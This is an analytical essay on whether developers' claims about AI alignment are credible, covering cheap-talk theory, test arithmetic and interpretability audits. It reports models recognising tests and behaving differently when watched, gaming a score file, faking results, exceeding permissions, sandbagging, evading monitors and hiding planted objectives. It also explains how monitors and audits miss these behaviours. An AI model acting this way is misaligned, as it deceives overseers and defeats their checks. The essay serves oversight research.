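Suppose a model's reliability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The hospital wants to give the model a percentage of its work equal to its reliability, so a model with a reliability of 60 would get 60 percent. The developer wants a somewhat larger share. Each side loses more the further the actual share is from the one it wants, in either direction. The table shows the most the developer can credibly say.

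| Extra share the developer wants | Most informative credible statements |
|---|---|
| None | The exact number |
| 5 points | "0 to 13," "13 to 47" or "47 to 100" |
| 10 points | "0 to 30" or "30 to 100" |
| 25 points or more | Nothing |

In the second row, the officer gives the developer a share of the work equal to the average of the range it states, so "13 to 47" earns 30 percent and "47 to 100" earns about 73 percent. A developer whose model has a reliability of 46.7 wants 51.7 percent, which is equally far from both. Developers with less reliable models prefer the lower statement and the rest prefer the higher one, so neither group has a reason to lie. But the most favorable statement covers more than half of all models. A developer that wants the whole contract regardless of its model's reliability can't make any credible statement about it.

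### Shared interests, reputation and penalties

A developer shares some of the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe, since its owners and staff would suffer too, but it may bear only a small part of the loss. Suppose releasing a misaligned model would earn $2 billion, with a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs the public $1 trillion and bankrupts the developer, which is worth $50 billion. The developer's expected loss is $500 million, so it gains on average by releasing the model and calling it aligned, even though the public's expected loss is $10 billion.

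Reputation works when customers find out soon enough whether a claim was true. If a misaligned model caused visible harm in half of all years and an aligned one never did, a single year without harm would raise the officer's belief that the model is aligned from 70 to 82 percent. If a misaligned model caused harm in only 1 percent of years, ten years without harm would raise her belief to 72 percent, and developers replace their models long before ten years pass. When the harm is irreversible, customers may not learn that a developer was wrong until they can no longer undo it.

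*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* says that most theory covers two cases, verifiable information and cheap talk. A claim that carries a penalty for lying falls between them. Small penalties don't change much. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, showed that as the penalty for misreporting shrinks, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk. A penalty that applies only after a rare disaster is similarly weak. If a false claim wins a $10 million sale and has a 1 percent chance of exposure, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to deter it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it must exceed $100 billion, which few companies could pay.

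The developer may not know its model's goals, so even an honest claim gives outsiders no more information than the developer's evidence supports. The developer does know which tests it ran and what happened in them. A penalty for misreporting the tests or their results would be easier to enforce than a penalty for being wrong about the model's goals.

### What a test adds

Suppose aligned models pass a certain test 95 percent of the time and misaligned ones pass it 60 percent of the time. If the developer's model passes, the officer's belief that it is aligned should rise from 70 percent to 0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60), or 79 percent. But if misaligned models behave well because they recognize the test, they may also pass 95 percent of the time, and a pass should then leave her belief at 70 percent.

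More tests help only if misaligned models don't recognize them. The table adds a case where half of misaligned models recognize every test and the other half recognize none. Results on different tests are otherwise assumed to be independent.

| Misaligned models that recognize the tests | Belief after one pass | Belief after ten passes out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | Over 99% |
| Half | 74% | 82% |
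| All | 70% | 70% |

In the middle row, even a thousand passes wouldn't raise her belief above about 82 percent, because they would rule out only the misaligned models that don't recognize tests.

Failing a test is more informative than passing one. If misaligned models don't recognize the test, one failure lowers her belief that the model is aligned from 70 to 23 percent. A perfect record can even be weak evidence of misalignment, if a misaligned model recognizes tests and avoids the occasional mistakes an aligned model would make.

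### How often do models recognize tests?

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. They often search the model's written reasoning for remarks that a situation seems artificial. This method misses a model that notices the test and doesn't mention it. Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model didn't say it was in an evaluation for its main case studies of misbehavior in simulated deployments. The company acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

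The blog post *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that this model voiced suspicions of being tested more often than its recent predecessors, although one set of data suggested the opposite. Anthropic still judged the overall risk very low. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic again reported elevated evaluation awareness, though less than in some other recent models. To address this, it mainly tried to make tests resemble real work, using Anthropic's own code and drawing on real sessions that gave the model good opportunities to undermine the company. It thought evaluation awareness was unlikely to have significantly weakened its conclusions.

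Anthropic also monitors how its staff use its models. In fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, so this evidence avoids part of the problem. But the model may seldom have had a good chance to escape correction during ordinary work, and the evidence depends on the monitoring detecting what the model did.

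In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. Besides test results, it cites its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and the particular way it trained the models in question. These arguments support one another less than they appear to if they share a weakness. Experience with earlier models, for instance, is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed any misalignment in them. One limitation listed in the report is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

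A researcher writing for Redwood Research agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos Preview, but "substantially on priors," meaning largely because of existing beliefs. The researcher thought Anthropic had often used weak evidence to argue that its assessment would have detected a misaligned model. The purchasing officer is in a similar position if, after reading the test results, she still thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the model is aligned.

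### OpenAI's most aligned model

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called Astra its most aligned model and cited a new test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked an unauthorized target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

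In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, the ranking was reversed, and Astra attacked systems outside the limits of its task more often than Sol did. The two results are compatible because the tasks, and perhaps the versions of Astra, differed. But a purchasing officer who had seen only OpenAI's result would have expected Astra to do better in the institute's test. A score of zero in one situation is weak evidence of how a model will behave in the next if the models' ranking can reverse between the two.

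OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) supports the company's claim with a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. It also reports that Astra has more control over its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose (*sandbagging*) without being detected, and it could sometimes get past the monitors while carrying out sabotage that testers had asked for.

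A drop in flags can mean that a model misbehaves less or that it hides more of its misbehavior. If Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitors caught 80 percent, it would get 80 flags. Astra would get 40 if it misbehaved in 50 tasks and the monitors caught the same share, or if it misbehaved in 100 tasks and they caught only 40 percent. OpenAI's evidence of concealment comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra hides misbehavior on its own initiative. The monitors also see the model's actions, not just its reasoning. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but the published figures don't show how much.

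OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show. In another passage, quoted by Transformer, OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it." Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it didn't like. OpenAI had little commercial reason to publish the warning in the card, so that warning is more credible than the claim to have built the most aligned model.

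### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic sums up the risk of serious harm from misaligned models in a few words, which it has changed several times. The first version appeared in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025).

| Date | Subject | Anthropic's verdict on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
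| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Remains low |

Anthropic changed its verdict in the August risk report, before it released Opus 5.5. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, including its own three break-ins. A customer who compared only the cards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 might instead conclude that the newer model was more dangerous.

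By 24 July, when Anthropic published the "very low" verdict on Opus 5, it had found those break-ins in its records. The verdict therefore depended partly on which records the company had examined, and it could change even if a model's goals stayed the same.

The words are also broad, like the ranges in Crawford and Sobel's theory. Anthropic still described the risk as "very low" after saying in April that it had risen. In the same report, it disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said that this standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. A reader could learn more from that admission than from the "very low" rating.

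The change to "low" is informative because a developer that always chose the most reassuring phrase would not have made it. It would have been more informative before the break-ins became public, when customers had no reason to expect the change.

### Does the wording separate developers?

Both companies use superlatives. Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioral audit, which puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the newer model had the best score yet on that audit. OpenAI's superlative about Astra covered rivals' models as well as its own. If scores on its own tests keep rising, a developer can truthfully call almost every new model its most aligned, even if the model is still far from safe.

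Anthropic's wording is somewhat easier to check because it names the test. The company also doesn't claim an improvement every time. It reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior. A superlative is more informative when it comes from a developer that sometimes reports a worse result.

Anthropic's caveat about Mythos 5.1 is also similar to OpenAI's about Astra. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. It considered this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

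Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) compared 22 model and system cards and supporting documents, about 476,000 words, in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* They found that claims such as "most aligned model" are much harder to compare than coding or mathematics scores. The purchasing officer can't tell from this wording which company has the better-aligned model, though both admit their tests have limits, which is a small point in favor of each.

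Mentioning outside testing can make claims about a model's goals look better supported than they are. Anthropic's launch post for Opus 5.5 says that METR and others tested the model before release, and the next sentence gives the model's result on Anthropic's own alignment audit. But METR (2026) studied how much the model might speed up AI research, and said it did not attempt to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

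METR examined Anthropic's argument about misalignment in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions. Reviewers who have only the report can find gaps in its argument but can't check whether the model behaves as the report says.

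### Evidence instead of verdicts

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk mainly about verifying developers' safety claims. She thinks their claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. She would rather developers and outside investigators published far more of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other researchers could judge it themselves.

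Cotra helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, so she has a stake in this kind of work. She sees three benefits in publication. Developers would learn enough about one another's methods to try them, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists who don't stand to profit from faster AI development could take part in setting safety standards. Readers could tell which evaluators had investigated well, so a developer would gain less from hiring a friendly one.

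Apollo Research starts from a developer's specific claims, which is the better method when a claim is precise. Cotra would have investigators propose their own hypotheses about the risk and look for creative ways to test them, which can uncover problems that the developer never made a claim about.

Published evidence would give the purchasing officer material that experts she trusts could examine, in place of one sentence of cheap talk. If Anthropic published transcripts from its audit, those experts could judge how artificial the scenarios looked and how often the model seemed suspicious. They would still have to trust that the transcripts were genuine and that the company hadn't left out the worst ones. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable, and METR itself didn't publish the prompts or code behind its Hugging Face report.

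Publishing tests could also make evaluation awareness worse, because later models may be trained on the text and then recognize similar scenarios more easily. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing old tests and keeping new ones private. But even complete transcripts of a model behaving well leave her belief at 70 percent if a misaligned model would have recognized the test and behaved the same way. OpenAI concluded from Astra's results that researchers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's chain of thought. One possibility is to examine the model's internal computations.

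## Could interpretability audits make claims about goals checkable?

If an aligned model and a misaligned one behave the same in every test but would behave differently elsewhere, they must differ internally. *Interpretability*, the study of a model's internal computations, might let an auditor find that difference before the model does any harm. A customer such as a hospital would then have evidence about the model's goals that good behavior in tests can't provide.

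### How an audit of a model's internals works

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Certain patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts, such as "France" or "fake." An auditor looks for patterns linked to something worrying, such as deception, a hidden objective or awareness of being tested. The auditor then observes when those patterns are active and changes them to see whether the model's behavior changes too.

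Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a harmless example. When researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the pattern for "spider" was active partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant," Claude answered 6. This change is evidence that the spider pattern helped produce the original answer rather than just accompanying it.

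The table lists some of the main tools, along with weaknesses that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe in *AuditBench* and Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

| Tool | How it works | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A simple classifier learns to recognize one concept in the activations | It finds only what researchers thought to look for |
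| Sparse autoencoder | A separate network breaks the activations down into many features | Someone has to work out what each feature means |
| Steering | Researchers add a pattern, such as one for honesty, and compare the model's answers | It can make a model admit to faults it doesn't have |
| Activation oracle | Another model describes the activations in ordinary language | It may make things up |
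| Jacobian lens | A calculation lists words that the activations make the model more likely to say | It misses concepts that have no one-word name |

### A hidden objective planted on purpose

Researchers can't tell whether an audit has worked unless they already know what it should find. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues therefore gave a model a hidden objective. They trained it to believe that reward models, which automatically score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. When asked for a banana bread recipe, for example, it tended to add chocolate.

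Four teams then tried to discover the objective. The experiment compared black-box access, which lets a team study only what a model writes, with white-box access, which also lets the team examine the model's internals. Three of the teams succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. That is encouraging, but with only four teams and one model, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. The result also doesn't show how often the teams would have suspected a hidden objective in a model that had none.

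The teams' success wasn't necessarily due to interpretability either. One technique from the experiment, which auditors can use without examining the model's activations, makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can bring out information that the model doesn't reveal as an assistant.

A later experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), set conditions closer to what a hospital would need. One team prepared a group of models, and a second team had to identify which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on certain tests. To win outright, the second team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 percent or more for every model that was doing it and at 50 percent or less for every model that wasn't. It also needed evidence that a referee found reasonably easy to follow. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access wasn't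 enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

An AI agent can audit the same model repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas a team of people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audit every model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent listed ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any was right.

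| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a helper that writes openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation and a helper that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation and a helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Tools that examine a model's internals helped mainly on the easiest group of models, where they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. Training can make all these tools less effective, and average success across them fell from 51.3 percent on the easiest group to 22.2 percent on the hardest.

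Some interpretability tools helped with particular behaviors. One group of models was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. In the easiest version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle. With either of two black-box tools, it discovered the behavior in 15.

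The agent also failed to use good evidence. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the examples in the test. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made the audits worse, because the steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have and the agent pursued the false confessions.

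These success rates may still be too optimistic for a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained one narrow behavior into each model, and earlier research suggests that such training changes a small, recognizable part of a model's internals. A goal that arose by accident in ordinary training might be spread more widely and harder to find. Many of the planted behaviors also weren't goals in the sense that worries people. A model can flatter its users or grow more peppy as a conversation goes on without having any plan to escape its developer's control.

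The agent was a small model, though, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that its results could improve if it used the tools better. A stronger agent or a skilled human team might find more.

### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic also uses interpretability to audit models that it releases. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to six scenarios from the company's audits of Claude models. The lens turns activations into a ranked list of words with the formula

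lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

h is the list of activations at one layer. J is a table of how a small change in each activation affects the model's final layer, at the same point in the text and at later points, averaged over 1,000 text samples. W converts the final layer's numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and norm and softmax rescale the numbers. Averaging picks out words that a pattern of activations makes the model more likely to say in general, not only in one particular text.

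In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. As it typed the false numbers, "manipulation" appeared near the top of the lens's list. In another test, Opus 4.6 failed to find a flaw in some software and decided to insert a fake one. "Panic" appeared when it changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word related to deception. In an example from the Opus 4.5 system card, the model ignored invented search results about Anthropic without explaining why, and the lens listed "fake," "injection" and "fraud."

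These readings help explain what the model was doing at that moment. They make it less likely, for instance, that Opus 4.6 edited the score file by mistake. But "manipulation" could appear whether the model was cheating to please the user or for a longer-term purpose of its own, so the reading doesn't identify the model's goal.

Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the blackmail scenario that Anthropic had used on earlier models. Sonnet never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71 percent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake," "fictional" and "simulation," Sonnet mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7 percent.

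Sonnet's good behavior therefore seems to have depended partly on recognizing the test. But it still refused in most of the altered runs, often because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong. An auditor could make a pass more informative by rerunning a whole set of safety tests this way.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more cautious about the blackmail result. In his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he suggested that the intervention may only have stopped Sonnet from writing words such as "test." A model that has written that it is being tested is more likely to behave well, so blocking those words could change its behavior even if it still recognized the test. He still thought there was probably some real effect, because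 Sonnet never attempted blackmail in the original runs, including those where it didn't mention a test.

### Two planted goals under the lens

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model with the bias for chocolate. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 readings at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The researchers also applied an older tool, the logit lens, to the first model at the same points and found neither word.

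The result is striking for a model that conceals its objective, but the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know would have to pick out "reward" and "bias" from ordinary readings such as "chat," "assistant" and "bot," and then work out what those two words meant.

The second model is somewhat closer to a natural case because it learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to misbehave in ways that nobody had directly trained. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens readings included words such as "fraud," "secretly" and "trick," while a comparison model's readings contained essentially none. However, many of these words had already appeared earlier, when the model had been trained only on documents about cheating and had not yet practiced it. The lens may therefore detect the subjects of a model's recent training documents as well as what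 the model is disposed to do. Nanda raised a similar concern, that training a model on one narrow subject can make that subject show up everywhere in its internals.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is enough to monitor alignment. A model may carry out a well-practiced behavior automatically, without activating any pattern the lens can read. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, and a plan may not show up clearly if no single word names its central idea. An auditor who finds nothing alarming in the list therefore can't conclude that the model has no alarming goal.

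### How strong would an audit have to be?

Suppose a hospital's purchasing officer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a model is aligned, and wants to be 99 percent sure before she lets it run the hospital's computers overnight. If aligned models pass the audit 95 percent of the time, Bayes's rule implies that misaligned models can pass at most about 2.2 percent of the time for a pass to make her that sure.

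1. Her starting odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. Odds of 99 to 1 are about 42.4 times higher.
2. A pass multiplies her odds by the aligned models' pass rate divided by the misaligned models' pass rate, which is 0.95/q.
3. Setting 0.95/q equal to 42.4 gives q = 0.022.

The audit must therefore catch about 98 percent of misaligned models. This requirement depends on how likely an observer thought it was, before the audit, that the model was aligned. If she already put the chance at 90 percent, the audit could miss up to 8.6 percent of misaligned models.

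No published error rate comes close to supporting the 2 percent figure. The table shows what she should believe after a clean audit if real misaligned goals were as easy to find as the behaviors in AuditBench, again assuming that 95 percent of aligned models pass.

| Audit | Misaligned models it misses | Belief after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 64.5% | 77% |
| Best tool, all models | 42.0% | 84% |
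| Best tool, easiest models | 13.4% | 94% |
| What she needs | 2.2% | 99% |

The 95 percent figure is also only an assumption. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that has none. An agent that must always list ten suspected behaviors would list ten for that model too.

Proving that an audit is good enough would take many more models. Even auditors who never missed a misaligned model would have to test about 135 of them to show with 95 percent confidence that their miss rate is below 2.2 percent. Those models would have to differ substantially from one another, but AuditBench covers only 14 behaviors, with four versions of each. Nobody has a collection of naturally misaligned models whose true goals are known.

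### Nanda's objection

Nanda (2025) argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current approaches to interpretability would not reliably detect deception in AI far more capable than people, but still considered the research worthwhile as one layer of defense among several. According to a summary of Nanda's reasons, the methods make errors, researchers have no known right answers to compare the results with, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent. The last problem is the most serious for a developer that wants to certify its model as aligned. Finding one deceptive plan is enough to show that a model is misaligned, but an auditor who finds none may have looked in the wrong place.

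Nanda nonetheless argues against giving up on interpretability, because the alternatives are unreliable too. A sufficiently intelligent model could get around black-box tests. He proposes combining the methods. If five audits each missed 42 percent of misaligned models and passed 95 percent of aligned ones, and their errors were independent, a model that passed all five would be about 99 percent likely to be aligned. But about 23 percent of aligned models would fail at least one audit. The errors also probably wouldn't be independent, because a goal that leaves little trace in a model's activations may also leave little trace in its answers.

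Interpretability has improved since Nanda wrote, and his 2026 review of the Jacobian lens was favorable. Anthropic invited the review, but he works for a competitor and had little reason to flatter the company. He expected the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of odd behavior than for confirming them. He also expected many false positives and wanted more data on how often they occur, and he wrote that "basically no existing interpretability technique" reliably flags everything important. His position had not changed much, although he planned to reproduce the lens for auditing Google's Gemini models.

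Simple methods may be enough for some purposes. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he was a convert to probes, which he called boring but effective. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he wrote that his team had given up trying to understand models completely and now preferred work it could test on today's models. One of his examples was Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

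A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubted that anyone could convince others they had found a deceptive AI using evidence other than its behavior. A purchasing officer, for example, might reasonably be unconvinced by a list of words from layer 50 of a neural network. This is a different difficulty, and it matters more for a developer's credibility.

Interpretability audits can make some claims about goals checkable if auditors use a model's internals to decide what to ask it. In AuditBench, an agent saw sparse autoencoder features about regulation and asked about AI policy until the model displayed its bias. Anyone with access to the model could then ask the same questions. An audit that finds nothing produces no such demonstration, so outsiders have to trust the method.

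### What outsiders would need

For outsiders to trust a clean audit, somebody they trust would need access to the weights, because without the weights an auditor can't read or change the activations. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' access to include model internals and training processes. To protect the developer's secrets, they suggest that a few members of the audit team could examine the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

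Outsiders would also need proof that the audited model is the one they are using. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the audited weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights do. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could compute the fingerprint of its copy and compare it with the published one. A hospital that uses a model over the internet can't see the weights, so an inspector with access to the developer's servers would have to make the comparison repeatedly. The fingerprint should also cover the standing instructions and software that come with the model, since changes to these can alter its behavior even if the weights stay the same.

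Other researchers should be able to rerun an audit's methods. Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens, and Nanda's group tried it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The group reproduced the core findings, but its versions of the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of its own mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. Outsiders can check that the method works in general, but they can't repeat the experiments on Claude without Anthropic's permission. Checking that Anthropic read Claude's activations correctly would take a second auditor with the same access.

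Finally, outsiders would need to know the audit's error rates for both aligned and misaligned models. An independent body could measure these rates by giving auditors a mix of models with and without planted goals and not telling them which are which, much as the sandbagging game did. The body would have to keep making new models, because auditors would learn to recognize the old ones. The rates would apply only to planted goals, but outsiders could use them to reject audits that can't find even those.

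Customers also need audit results in a form they can use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that companies building on a general-purpose model would benefit from a structured argument for its safety that they could include in their own safety arguments. Developers don't currently provide one, but an audit with known error rates could supply part of it.

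### If audits became reliable

A reliable audit would turn a claim about a model's goals from one that outsiders can't check into something close to verifiable information. Even a developer that didn't know its model's goals could find out by running the audit privately. Developers whose models passed would publish their results, and customers would start to ask why other developers hadn't published theirs.

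The table shows what the purchasing officer should believe if every developer runs the audit and only those that pass publish the result. She again starts at 70 percent.

| Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Belief if the developer publishes a pass | Belief if it publishes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
| 95% | 42% | 84% | 17% |
| 60% | 42% | 77% | 62% |

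A published pass is convincing when misaligned models rarely pass the audit. If a developer withholds its result, that is strong evidence against its model only when aligned models rarely fail. With the audit in the last row, the developer could plausibly say that its model was wrongly flagged. Measuring how often audits raise false alarms would therefore do as much as better detection to make a refusal to publish informative, but hardly anyone currently measures this.

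Developers would also need a reason to want the certificate. Amodei has written that some financial and safety-critical businesses don't use AI because nobody can fully set limits on its behavior. If a reliable audit opened those markets, developers with aligned models would compete to pass it, and a hospital could require a pass before buying a model.

A developer might still have many versions of a model audited until one passes. If misaligned models pass 2.2 percent of the time, a developer that audited 30 different misaligned versions would have about a 49 percent chance of getting at least one pass. The auditor would have to report how many versions it had examined, as a registry would for ordinary tests.

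A silent developer could also claim that it never ran the audit, but that excuse is weaker when the audit requires few resources. Nanda's group built a rough Jacobian lens for an open model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight chips, although a full audit would also need skilled people to interpret the readings.

The need to protect its methods would be a better excuse for a developer to refuse an audit. Suppose one in five developers refuses every audit for this reason, whether or not its model is aligned, and the rest behave as in the first row of the table. The officer should then estimate a 36 percent chance, instead of 11 percent, that a silent developer's model is aligned. If auditors could work at the developer's offices without removing any secrets, fewer developers could use this excuse, and she could again treat a refusal as a likely failure.
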